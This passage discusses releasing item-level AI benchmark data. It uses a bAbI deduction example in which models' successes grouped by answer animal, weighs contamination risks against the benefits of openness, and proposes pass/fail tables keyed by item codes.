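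Item-level data can also reveal that a benchmark measures something unexpected. One part of the bAbI benchmark tests simple deduction with questions such as this: wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, so what is Emily afraid of? Researchers grouped the questions according to which models got them right, and the groups closely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. This pattern was not visible in the overall score. If the questions measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not have mattered. Some models seem to have tended to name certain animals, perhaps because wolves are more frightening than mice in ordinary text.

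The main objection to releasing item-level data is contamination. Published questions are more likely to end up in training data, and publishing models' correct answers amounts to publishing the answer key. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that outsiders can investigate suspected leaks only if they have the data. It also suggests holding back some items, restricting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication.

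The filtering argument is the weakest part of that reply, because filters miss most reworded copies and only help if developers choose to use them. The proposals for holding back or delaying items are better. RehearsalBench went further and kept the simulator, the fictional banks and the real cases private, publishing only each model's results. This protects future tests, but outsiders can't check which cases produced the agreement.

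Testers could provide much of the benefit without publishing the questions, by immediately releasing a table of passes and failures with a code number for each item. Researchers could use the table to compare two models item by item, fit a factor model and find items that strong models fail and weak ones pass. The table would not have explained the bAbI result, which depended on reading the answers. Testers could publish the questions once the best models had saturated the benchmark, when a leak would do much less harm.
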